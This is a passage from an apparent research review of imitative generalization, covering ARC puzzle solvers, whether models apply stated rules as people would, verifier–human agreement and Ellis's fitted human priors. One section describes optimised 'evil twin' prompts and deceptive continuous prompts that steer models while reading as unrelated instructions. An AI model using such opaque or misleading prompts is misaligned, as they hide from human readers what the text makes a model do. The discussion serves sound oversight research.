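Difficulty perceiving the grids also limited GPT-4's performance. It received them as text, and could recognise lines, rectangles and repetition but had trouble with scaling, movement and containment. For comparison, a 2020 program by a competitor known as Icecuber, which searched over hand-designed grid operations and used no language model, solved 43% of the same 100 puzzles.

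### What a program does to the likelihood

A deterministic program assigns probability 1 to the answer it computes and 0 to every other answer, whereas a person who assumes z might spread probability over several answers. The log likelihood of the examples is therefore 0 if the program reproduces all of them and minus infinity if it gets even one cell wrong. Once the program exists, computing this score takes a fraction of a second and involves no judgment.

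Wang and colleagues also tried a softer score that needs no program. They had GPT-3 estimate how probable the examples were under each of GPT-4's hypotheses and ranked them by that estimate. On 21 puzzles where GPT-4 had written a correct hypothesis, that hypothesis ranked in the top 16 of 64 only 10 times. GPT-4 also scored only 19% when it was given correct hypotheses written by humans and had to apply them itself.

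Running a program gives an exact score, but the score applies to the program, and a person might read the original sentence differently. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of rule learning with language models, illustrates the difference with the sentence "Sam is a dragon". An English reader may conclude that Sam is dangerous, and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune. In code, the sentence implies only what the programmer has written into the definition of a dragon.

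On ARC, the mismatch occurred in both directions. For one puzzle, a person had written a correct rule that mentioned a "color pattern on the left side". GPT-4 read this as the whole of the first three columns and wrote a wrong program. It wrote a correct program from its own hypothesis, which described the pattern as a 3×3 coloured square. A verifier of this kind can therefore reject a sentence that people would have applied correctly.

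It can also accept a sentence that people could not apply. One condensed hypothesis was to extract the coloured shapes and "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern", but it specified no pattern. GPT-4 still wrote a correct program, which placed two copies of the shape side by side, because the example grids in its prompt contained the missing information. This is a serious departure from the human likelihood, where people work from z without studying the data. A fairer test would give the model writing the program only the sentence, without the examples. A high score would then show that the sentence conveyed the rule, at least to that model.

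### When fitting the examples is enough

An exact likelihood eliminates every program that gets any example wrong, and the prior ranks the rest. If the remaining programs all give the same answer on the test grid, their ranking makes no difference.

Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that programs that reproduced all the examples also solved the test grid, except on one puzzle. On ARC's harder validation puzzles, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, found that about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave a wrong test answer. About half of these errors came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have corrected them.

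Part of the explanation is that each grid example rules out many false rules. A photograph labelled "husky" or "not husky" rules out fewer, because a false rule has only two answers to choose from and will often get it right. A 10×10 grid with ten colours has 10^100 possible fillings, so a false rule is very unlikely to produce the right one by luck. A false rule can still fit the examples if it differs from the true one only on cases they don't include. For instance, if every example grid is symmetrical from left to right, turning it through 180 degrees gives the same result as flipping it upside down. A test grid without that symmetry would then expose the wrong choice, much as a husky on grass would. ARC's designers chose examples from which people can work out the intended rule, so such ambiguity is rare.

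A program that stores each example's output and returns a blank grid for anything else would pass exact checking, but it would be useless on new inputs. The system avoids such programs only because GPT-4 seldom writes them when asked for a rule. GPT-4's tendencies therefore act as a weak prior, as GPT-3's did in the work of Zhong and colleagues. Nobody has compared GPT-4's tendencies with what people find plausible. Wang and colleagues note that their method approximates Bayesian inference in which the language model supplies the candidates, provided that programs that fit the examples but are wrong remain rare.

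Li and colleagues put human judgment into this step more deliberately. They wrote up to 160 Python solutions to ARC training puzzles, each with a comment explaining the idea in plain language, and had language models recombine them into as many as 400,000 new puzzles. Models trained on these puzzles learned which kinds of rule are likely. Adding more handwritten solutions soon stopped helping, but generating more puzzles from the same solutions kept raising accuracy. For a narrow domain such as ARC, people may be able to convey a useful prior with a hundred or so good examples, without rating any hypotheses.

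### Stating a rule or predicting the answer

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether stating a rule helps at all. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same puzzles. One was trained for induction, which meant writing a program that explains the examples, and the other for transduction, which meant producing the test grid with no intermediate rule.

On 400 validation puzzles, with two attempts at each, induction solved 18.8% and transduction 15.3%, but each method failed on most of the puzzles the other solved. Chance does not explain why they solved different puzzles, because each method solved mostly the same ones when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points. Induction did better on counting, exact computation and combinations of several ideas, while transduction did better on looser visual concepts.

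Running a program on the examples shows whether it fits them, but the search may not find one that does. Direct prediction always gives an answer, but that answer can't be checked in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore tried induction first and used transduction only when no program fitted. This solved 26.5% of the tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's ARC competition, all the top-scoring entries combined the two approaches, and the best submissions using either one alone scored around 40%.

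The puzzles that only transduction solved are awkward for imitative generalization, because one network learned something from the examples that an otherwise identical network could not express in Python. It might still be possible to state the rule in plain language, which can describe loose concepts that are tedious to program.

### Evolving instructions in English

Jeremy Berman's work on ARC gives some support to that last possibility. In late 2024 Berman led one of the public leaderboards. His system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions, kept those that did best on the examples and asked the model to improve them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported at the time that the system scored 53.6%, while the model on its own scored 14%.

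By 2025 the original puzzles had become ARC-AGI-1, and there was a harder collection called ARC-AGI-2. Berman writes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that Python functions for the new puzzles tended to be long and brittle, so the next system evolved English instructions instead. The model Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok-4 apply each set to the example grids, and the set's score is the share of examples they get right, with partial credit for correct cells. If no set is perfect, Grok-4 sees where the outputs went wrong and revises each of the best five sets separately. If that fails too, it reads the five best sets together and writes five new ones. The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

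Berman's system is closer to Barnes's search than Hypothesis Search is, because it tests the text itself, and the likelihood comes from a reader who has to interpret that text. But the reader is the same model that wrote the text, so the score may reward wording that works for Grok-4 but confuses people. The system also uses no prior, and nobody checked whether people following the winning instructions would produce the same grids.

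Writing rules in English did not clearly work better than writing them in code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system by Eric Pang from the same month that evolves a growing library of Python programs. It scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for $476, while Berman's scored 29.4% for $3,648. Later designs combine the two approaches. Imbue (2026) evolves Python programs for ARC-AGI-2 and has the model describe the rule in plain language before it writes each one. The scores come from running the program, so a poor description does no harm if the code is right. An April 2026 leaderboard entry by the company Noemon learns a set of instructions through repeated checking and revision, and solved 92.5% of the public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

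Other successful entries state no rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the leading teams in the 2025 competition briefly trained a model's weights on each puzzle's own examples. The winner scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles under a tight limit on computing cost. Whatever such a model learns about a puzzle stays in its weights, so there is no text for a person to read.

### Whether the best systems still state their rules

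The best language models now score about as high as people on the original ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. In November 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Fable 5.2 and the best version of Gemini 4 had the same score on ARC-AGI-1, and scored 93.8% and 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Small systems have improved too. In the 2026 competition, whose entries run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

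These frontier models receive the examples and return a grid, which counts as transduction under the definition in *ARC Prize 2024*. They reason at length before answering and may well formulate a rule in words. But no separate reader applies that rule to the examples, and the answer need not follow from it. In 2023, developers had reason to make a model state and test a rule just to improve its accuracy. By late 2026, they mostly no longer needed to do so for puzzles of this kind, and those who still ask for the rule want people to be able to inspect or use it.

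Explicit rules remained useful for longer on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they did. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 95.4%. The higher score includes a second attempt at any game that scored below 80, with the better result kept, but retries cannot account for most of the gain. Another system on the community leaderboard, Retrodict, requires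 a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the model can make another move, and scored 99.9%.

Letting a model keep its reasoning was another way to close the gap. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense it as it grew. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning in this way, according to Faisal, but 70.3% with the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes that setup as carrying forward the notes a model chooses to keep.

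Those notes roughly correspond to z, because the model writes them about the game and then plays from them. The 30-point difference suggests that the notes omit something useful in the reasoning, although the two setups may differ in other ways too. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard setup, at 81.2%. Nobody has reported how well a person would play with only a model's notes for guidance.

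## Whether a model applies a hypothesis as a person would

A model's notes about a game may help it play but be useless to a person. That would be a serious defect in imitative generalization, which works only if the model standing in for people uses the hypothesis z as they would. The model might instead ignore z and answer from its own knowledge, make mistakes while trying to follow z, or react to wording that means nothing to a human reader.

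Random mistakes do the least damage. Suppose the model standing in for people gets one yes-or-no question in ten wrong, whatever the hypothesis. If people using a hypothesis would be right on a share a of the questions, the hypothesis scores 0.1 + 0.8a. The gaps between hypotheses shrink, but their order stays the same. Mistakes that depend on a hypothesis's wording are worse because they can change the order, and a search for high scores will tend to select the hypotheses whose scores they raise most.

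### Rules that GPT-4 wrote but could not follow

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, had GPT-4 infer rules from a few examples in a loop much like Hypothesis Search. In each round, GPT-4 writes up to five candidate rules. A symbolic interpreter (a parser or other program that executes rules exactly) applies each rule to the examples, and the loop keeps the rule that gets the most right. If that rule fails on some examples, GPT-4 sees them and writes new candidates. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

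They used four sets of tasks. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects switch on a machine. In MiniSCAN, it learns a small grammar that turns made-up words into sequences of colours. In List Functions, it finds the rule that changes one list of numbers into another. MiniARC is a version of ARC with 5×5 grids.

The interpreter never receives the examples from which GPT-4 inferred the rule. For lists and grids, GPT-4 writes the Python program from the sentence alone, so the sentence has to contain the information the program needs. A vague hypothesis therefore cannot succeed by relying on the examples, as it could in Hypothesis Search, where the prompt also included them.

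Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4 itself apply its final rules to new examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks with every new example correct, followed in brackets by the percentage of individual examples correct.

| Tasks | GPT-4 answers directly, with no rule | Interpreter applies GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 applies its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28 (64) | 59 (83) | 47 (78) |
| MiniSCAN | 0 (62) | 85 (93) | 0 (68) |
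| List Functions | 40 (65) | 61 (71) | 50 (66) |
| MiniARC | 14 (33) | 15 (19) | 5 (11) |

When the interpreter applied the rules, they were clearly more accurate than direct answers on every set except MiniARC, where direct answers got more of the individual grids right. When GPT-4 applied the same rules, accuracy fell on all four sets. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 showed the same pattern wherever they had written usable rules. On MiniSCAN, Claude 2's rules produced the right answer 41% of the time when the parser applied them and 4% of the time when Claude 2 did.

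On MiniSCAN, the drop from 93% to 68% on individual examples measures the problem better than the fall from 85% to 0% on whole tasks, which exaggerates it. Each task has ten new examples, and a reader who gets 68% of examples right, with errors falling at random, would get all ten right on only about 2% of tasks.

The List Functions results suggest that GPT-4 has trouble carrying out rules even when it understands them. This is a narrower failing than the one Qiu and colleagues describe, who conclude that models propose rules without understanding them. When GPT-4 turned the rules into programs, the programs solved 61% of the tasks, but it solved only 50% when it had to carry out the steps itself. Asking it to think step by step didn't help, and on ACRE this reduced the share of tasks solved from 47% to 25%.

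Errors of this kind also undermine the search for a hypothesis. When GPT-4 checked its own candidate hypotheses during the search, in place of the interpreter, it solved 32% of the ACRE tasks, 52% of List Functions, 9% of MiniARC and none of MiniSCAN.

In an ablation (a test with one component removed) in Hypothesis Search, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the ARC grid directly from a stated hypothesis, without writing a program. It scored 19% whether the hypothesis was its own or written by people, only two points more than with no hypothesis. The same human-written hypotheses helped far more when GPT-4 could turn them into programs. A verifier like this is nearly useless for choosing the hypothesis z, because its answers hardly change when z does.

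### How people judged the rules

Qiu and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to write rules for 50 List Functions tasks and 50 MiniARC tasks. Other crowdworkers compared these with GPT-4's rules for clarity and for fit to the examples. On List Functions, the two sets of rules were about equally clear, though GPT-4's sometimes fitted the examples less well. On MiniARC, people's rules were much clearer and fitted the examples much better.

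One MiniARC puzzle works like Tetris. A crowdworker wrote that the yellow shape slides down and that any row it completes disappears. For the same puzzle, GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions about cells containing 4 or 1 and the values of their neighbours. The human rule is short because it relies on what a reader knows about falling objects. A verifier needs that knowledge to score such a rule fairly. If it applies lists of conditions better than rules like the crowdworker's, it will favour hypotheses that people find hard to use.

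People didn't agree well about clarity either. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, it was 0.53 for fit to the examples but only 0.13 for clarity. People's ratings of a hypothesis's clarity may therefore be a poor guide to whether they can use it.

When the researchers put errors in one of every eight examples, the share of GPT-4's rules that raters judged to fit at least as well as people's rules fell by 58%, and the corresponding share for people's rules fell by 39%. With a warning that some examples might be wrong, the drops were 31% for GPT-4 and 34% for people. Much of GPT-4's larger drop therefore came from the lack of a warning.

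For a rough idea of human ability, the paper cites earlier studies in which people averaged about 80% on MiniSCAN and 46% on List Functions. The set-ups differed, and the List Functions participants only had to guess new outputs, not write a rule. The crowdworkers in the 2023 study wrote and rated rules, but they did not apply GPT-4's rules to new cases, which would have come closest to measuring the human likelihood.

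### Text that works on a model but tells a reader nothing

A model can also get more out of a text than a person can. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna, a small open model, write 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they then searched for a different prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. The results were mostly garbled strings, which they call evil twins because they have nearly the same effect as the original instructions despite being unreadable.

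For comparison, GPT-4 read the responses and wrote a sensible guess at the instruction. For 92% of the instructions, the best search found a garbled prompt that reproduced the original's effect more closely than GPT-4's guess did. Many of the prompts also worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4 judged that 75 of the 100 prompts got a fully faithful response from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself, and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

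The search maximises the sum of log P(d | p) over the responses d, where p is the prompt. This is the likelihood term of imitative generalization, with a language model in place of the person and no prior added. So the experiment shows what a strong search can find when nobody checks that people can use the text. A person given one of these strings would often predict little better than with no hypothesis, so the human likelihood would be low.

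Melamed and colleagues tried to make the prompts readable. Penalizing text to which the model assigned low probability gave a worse match than the unrestricted search on about 70% of the instructions. Limiting the search to common English words made little difference to the match. A fluency penalty is a poor substitute for a human prior, because fluent text can still be false or misleading.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, produced text that misleads a reader. They used continuous prompts, which are sequences of number vectors that, unlike words, can be adjusted smoothly in training. One way to read such a prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose vector is nearest. They trained prompts to do one task well while staying close to the words of an unrelated text.

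They used GPT-2, five classification tasks and 62 target texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. On average, the words nearest to the prompt matched the target text almost completely, while accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with unrestricted prompts. So a prompt that made the model classify film reviews as positive or negative could read as instructions for a different task. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts.

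Because text has no gradient, a developer might optimise vectors and translate them into words at the end, but the translation could describe a different task from the one the vectors perform. Searching over actual words avoids that mismatch, but evil twins show that words can mislead too. Even in otherwise readable instructions, a leftover phrase can trigger behaviour that a reader wouldn't expect. In all these cases, people would predict badly from the text, so the weakness comes from letting a model make the predictions for them.

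### Following stated rules in 2025 and 2026

Models have improved most at applying short, explicit rules. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the facts they needed and counted how many steps they could carry out. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it could not reason in writing, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. In 2023, prompting GPT-4 to work step by step had not fixed this problem, but models trained to reason do much better when they can reason in writing.

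In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for both a rule and a grid on ARC-style puzzles. When the puzzles were given as text, the grid matched the stated rule in 98% of cases for o3, 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, including cases where a wrong grid followed from a wrong rule. The evidence that the models applied their stated rules is weakened because each model produced the rule and the grid in the same answer, and may have worked out the grid before wording the rule. A separate copy of the model given only the rule might do worse.

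Their study also shows that a rule can depend on something people do not see. The models received colours as numbers, while human participants saw coloured pictures. For one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. Another model could follow this rule exactly, but a person would not know which colour had the lower number. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that missed the intended idea or was wrong, while the share was about 9% among human rules that the researchers could classify.

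Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, tested rules written in text, without code, on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. One call to a model inferred the rule, and a separate call applied it to new sentences. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the puzzles when it answered directly and 47% when it used a written rule. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 65% and 63%. A simpler method, which wrote and corrected the rule in one conversation, scored 25% with GPT-5.5 and 33% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

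So GPT-5.5 still scored about 12 percentage points lower with a written rule. The experiment doesn't show whether the rule left something out or the second call misapplied it. The calls that wrote and revised the rule also had access to the examples, so the written plan may include information from the examples in a form that a person would not have drawn from the rule.

Models get mixed results when they apply longer bodies of rules. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), every frontier model tested on the UK Home Office's English-language requirement scored 100%, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 49%. The perfect scores are more believable because the paper compares the models with a competing rule-checking product made by its own authors. *DeonticBench* (2026), which has 6,232 problems about taxes, baggage, immigration and housing law, found that frontier models were still weak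 on the harder problems and that more reasoning did not reliably help. Some failures on such tests are due to flaws in the tests. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited several and found, for instance, that RuleArena's airline problems depended on an unstated objective.

The remaining errors are more common when an instruction goes against what models do by default. *Harness-IF* (2026) measured how often 12 frontier models followed individual instructions during coding work. GPT-5.5 followed 83% of them overall but 77% of those that went against the defaults, and all 12 models showed a gap in the same direction. A verifier with this tendency will give lower scores to hypotheses that conflict with its defaults, even if people could apply them easily. The model's own prior would then influence the result through the likelihood term, which defeats much of the purpose of asking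 people for their priors.

A model's prior knowledge can also make it hard to tell whether a rule is useful. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, models scored between 52% and 93% without seeing the relevant rules, and most of their errors disappeared when they were given the rules. The improvement shows that the models used the text. But the best model already knew most of the answers, so on most questions it might have scored as well with a useless rule as with a good one.

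A model asked to apply a hypothesis may use its own knowledge instead, as the dog photographs in Barnes's example illustrate. Her labellers cannot tell breeds apart, so their answers depend on the hypothesis, z. A current vision model knows what a husky looks like and could label the photographs correctly even when given the hypothesis about white pixels. To stand in for the labellers, it has to answer as someone without that knowledge would. Rising accuracy on ordinary tests is weak evidence that it does this. One check is to give the model a false rule and see whether it reaches the wrong answer that the rule implies.

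*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) found that stating a text game's rules well was less strongly correlated with playing efficiently in models (0.54 across models and tasks) than in humans (0.85). Some models may succeed by looking up similar examples they have already seen, without using a general rule.

### Agreement between model verifiers and human annotators

The natural standard for a verifier is that it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tests recent models against this standard. Models can meet it or come close on narrow questions. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), models judged whether an image caption supported, contradicted or omitted a particular statement. Over 347 judgments, three models had kappas of 0.89 to 0.92 with the majority of human annotators, whose agreement with each other was 0.94.

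*Auto-Features* (2026), a study of text about car features, reports a kappa of 0.68 between a model and a person and 0.64 between two people. The figure for two people comes from only 108 tasks, compared with 1,301 for the model and a person. The researchers claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional annotator.

People and models agree less when a question calls for more judgment. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model read 99 records of a model's reasoning. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on whether the reasoning had committed to a verdict early, and 0.58 on whether its checking was strong or weak. Agreement on questions like "how probable is this answer if z is true?" could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how much z leaves to the reader's judgment.

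A verifier can also have fairly high raw agreement when its errors all run in one direction. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026), GPT-5 checked 299 short texts for outside information that the instructions prohibited. A program found 79 violations. GPT-5 caught 14 of them and wrongly flagged none of the other 220 texts. It agreed with the program 78% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.24. A search that relied on GPT-5 for this check would let through about four in five violations.

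### Judging the texts that the search finds

These agreement figures were measured on ordinary samples of text, but a search selects the hypotheses that the verifier rates highest. Suppose a verifier agrees with people about nearly every hypothesis but greatly overrates one in a thousand. A search that tries ten hypotheses has about a 1% chance of trying an overrated one. A search that tries 10,000 will try about ten of them, and they will probably rank at the top.

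Barnes's third step addresses this directly by having people keep judging the hypotheses that the search reaches. If the leading text is an evil twin, people's predictions will be poor, and the retrained verifier should give the text a lower score. If the text is a sound rule that the verifier has been misreading, people's answers should raise its score.

The same training would teach the verifier which things people do not know. A model that recognises huskies would be trained on examples in which labellers using the white-pixel rule reject a husky on grass, and it would have to predict that answer to do well. General skill at following instructions cannot supply this information, because it is about the particular people whose judgment the scheme is trying to extend.

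No published experiment appears to have run this loop on hypotheses in plain language. Zhong and colleagues collected all their crowdworkers' votes before the search. Qiu and colleagues collected human ratings of rules produced by a search, but only to evaluate the finished rules. Beger and colleagues sorted their models' rules by hand and left the development of a reliable automatic judge to future research.

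A small trial would be feasible with existing materials. Crowdworkers could apply GPT-4's List Functions rules to new lists, and a verifier could learn to predict their answers, including their mistakes. Researchers could then search for rules twice, once against this verifier and once against an untrained model. If new crowdworkers applied the rules from the first search more accurately, that would be the first direct support for the third step.

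## Learning a prior over hypotheses from human judgments

A verifier that applies hypotheses as people do supplies only the human likelihood, so the human prior has to come from elsewhere. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis learned such a prior by observing how people generalize from examples and finding the prior that best explains their judgments.

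### Fitting a prior to people's generalizations

The learner sees a few examples of a hidden concept, x₁ to x_K, and judges whether a new item belongs to it. Each hypothesis z is a short English description, such as "the number is a power of two". By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

p(z | x₁, …, x_K) ∝ p(z) × p(x₁ | z) × … × p(x_K | z).

The predicted chance that a new item belongs is the total posterior probability of all the hypotheses that include it.

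That total includes every possible English description, so Ellis approximates it. A language model reads the examples and proposes 50 to 100 descriptions. The system removes duplicates and translates each remaining description into a short Python program that determines exactly which items the description covers. It weights each description by its prior times its likelihood and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It ignores every description the language model did not propose.

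The prior itself is simple. A small pretrained network turns a description into 384 numbers, φ(z), that reflect its wording and meaning. The prior is then

p(z) ∝ exp(θ · φ(z)),

where θ is a list of 384 adjustable weights, or a single linear layer. Training chooses θ, along with a few other parameters, to maximise

Σ [r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)].

Here r is the share of people who accept a new item after seeing certain examples (or their average rating, rescaled from 0 to 1), and p is the system's prediction. The sum covers every combination of examples and new item. Each term is highest when p equals r, so the objective rewards the system for being as unsure as people are. For example, if 70% of people accept an item, a prediction of 0.7 scores -0.61 and 0.99 scores -1.39.

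The participants never see the descriptions. If they accept 32 and reject 24, training raises the weight of features found in descriptions that fit 32 but not 24. The weights belong to features rather than to particular sentences, so the fitted prior can score a description that nobody has proposed, which a search through new hypotheses would need.

### The Number Game

The first test was the Number Game, a task from Joshua Tenenbaum's work in cognitive science. The player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden rule, and has to guess which other numbers fit it. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. If they were drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule, each example has a probability of 1/n under a rule that allows n numbers. "Powers of two" allows six numbers, from 2 to 64, and "even numbers" allows 50. Ignoring noise, the likelihood ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about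 4,800 to 1 in favour of powers of two. Psychologists call this preference for narrow rules the size principle.

The same principle favours an even narrower rule, "16, 8, 2 and 64 only". It allows four numbers, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about five, times that of powers of two. A learner who went by likelihood alone would choose it and reject 32.

The prior prevents this. If people find the bare list 1,000 times less plausible than powers of two, the posterior odds are about 200 to 1 against the list. A large penalty is reasonable because there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four numbers from 100. Even if these lists equally shared a tenth of the prior probability, each would have a prior below three in 100 million.

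People are less certain than this arithmetic implies. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they still think another even number, such as 24, might belong. Ellis allows for this with a temperature, T, which raises every weight to the power 1/T before rescaling. With T at 4, odds of 4,800 to 1 shrink to about 8 to 1. The system also fits a noise level and a curve that converts probabilities into ratings. The prior is therefore only one of several fitted parts that make the predictions resemble people's answers, so it can't be read on its own as a list of what people believe.

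### How well the fitted prior predicts people

The Number Game data came from eight people, who rated test numbers on a scale from 1 to 7. Ellis started with a pretrained prior, the probability that a small language model assigns to the words of a description. With 50 to 100 proposals, this prior matched the ratings fairly well, and the tuned prior matched them very closely. Hypotheses written in Python matched clearly worse, even with a tuned prior over code. DreamCoder, a system that learns programs and its own prior over them, also did worse, even with about 10,000 hypotheses for each set of examples. GPT-4's direct answers about which numbers belonged were quite unlike people's.

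The eight people rated numbers for only eight sets of examples, which is little data for fitting nearly 400 parameters. The test used held-out ratings, but the training data included other ratings for the same sets of examples. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the prior works for new sets.

The second study used much more data, with 1,596 participants and 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue shape". In each round, a participant saw between one and five shapes, guessed which ones belonged to the concept and then learned the answer. With 100 proposals per round, the tuned system explained 81% of the variance in people's responses, far more than GPT-4 alone, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. The program-learning baseline here was a search over logical formulas, not DreamCoder. It made about a billion proposals and matched people somewhat less well.

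Tuning was crucial for the logical concepts, which can be worded in many ways. The pretrained prior was very sensitive to wording, so it could assign very different probabilities to two descriptions of the same concept.

For the final test, Ellis used different participants and different examples, but mostly the same 112 concepts. Sixteen people tried to learn the only two new concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". Using the prior fitted earlier, the system correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two rounds. It predicted four rounds for the second, and people needed three. This is the most relevant result for imitative generalization, which needs a prior that works on hypotheses outside its training data, but two concepts are little evidence.

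Ellis also tuned the system to give the right answers instead of people's answers. It then became slightly more accurate than people but predicted their answers less well, so the prior that best imitated people was not the best one for learning the concepts.

### Revising rules and choosing experiments

In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Ellis and colleagues extended the approach to a learner that gathers its own data. They used a version of Zendo, a game in which a hidden rule divides scenes of coloured blocks into two kinds. The player sees one scene that obeys the rule, then builds seven more, learning after each whether it obeys the rule. The player then classifies eight test scenes.

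The system keeps a small pool of rules in English. After each experiment, a language model rewrites the rules that explain the results worst, and the system reweights the pool. The language model then suggests scenes for the next experiment, and the system picks the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose result should change the weights most on average.

The prior in this system uses no human judgments and is inversely proportional to the number of words in a rule. The system resembled people more when it allowed for rules that hold only most of the time, but this also made it less accurate, as in the logical concepts study. When it treated rules as exact, it scored an average of 6.55 out of 8, while people scored 5.26. Allowing for exceptions lowered its score to 5.35 but greatly improved its predictions of people's individual answers. The log likelihood of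 those answers rose from -5,210 to -1,479, slightly better than the -1,539 of an earlier model whose parameters had been fitted to the players' behaviour.

The choice of experiments had a large effect too. The version with exact rules scored 4.72 when the language model chose the experiments, 5.84 when they were random and 6.55 when the system chose them by information gain. When the system could pick the most informative of ten candidate experiments, the language model's suggestions were no better than random ones.

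Developers who can collect new labels could use this method to depend less on the prior. They would look for cases on which the leading hypotheses disagree, such as a husky on grass, and label them. The method would not help with questions that nobody can label, which imitative generalization is mainly meant to address.

### What a fitted prior leaves unexplained

A larger Number Game dataset, with yes-or-no judgments on 255 sets of examples, allows a stricter test of whether a prior can account for how people generalize. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) used Tenenbaum's original model, which has a fixed list of 5,084 hypotheses. They gave each hypothesis its own prior probability and fitted these priors to people's answers. On sets of examples left out of the fitting, the model's correlation with people's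 answers rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. When they also let the likelihood of each hypothesis vary freely, the correlation reached 0.78. A neural network trained first to copy the Bayesian model and then on people's answers reached 0.81.

Most of the error on this dataset came from something other than the prior. People may derive predictions from hypotheses differently than the model does, or they may use hypotheses that are not on its list. These results show that a good match with people's answers can depend a lot on parts of a model other than its prior, but they don't show that the prior in Ellis's system is unimportant, because that system can propose hypotheses that Tenenbaum's list leaves out.

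Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which ones mattered. They measured how far its answers were from people's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance was 0.36 for the full model, 0.60 when the model used only the most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over many, and 0.66 when it also dropped the prior. Averaging therefore contributed more than the prior did. GPT-o1-mini's answers, in contrast, were closest to the version with no prior and no averaging, at a distance of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the full model.

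Because averaging is important, a search that returns a single z\* is a problem. If z\* states only one rule, people who rely on it will be more certain than people who had several rules in mind. Including uncertainty in z, as Barnes suggests, would address this but make z longer. Bazigaran and Sohn's results also suggest that the factor of 4,800 overstates how strongly people prefer narrow rules. A version of the model that ignored a rule's size and checked only whether the examples fitted it was slightly closer to people's answers than the full model, at 0.33.

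More recent language models can still differ sharply from people. In one item from *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments for comparing human and machine cognition, people and models judged whether 41 was likely to follow 15, 39 and 35. Only two of the 11 people answered yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. The researchers picked this item for its large disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

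### Three meanings of "human prior"

Ellis's prior is the one that best predicts how people generalize. Barnes's procedure would instead ask people how plausible each hypothesis is. A third possibility is the prior that people would endorse after thinking carefully and hearing arguments. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Christiano's complaint that neural networks have a prior "that fails to really capture our beliefs", and "our beliefs" could refer to any of these three.

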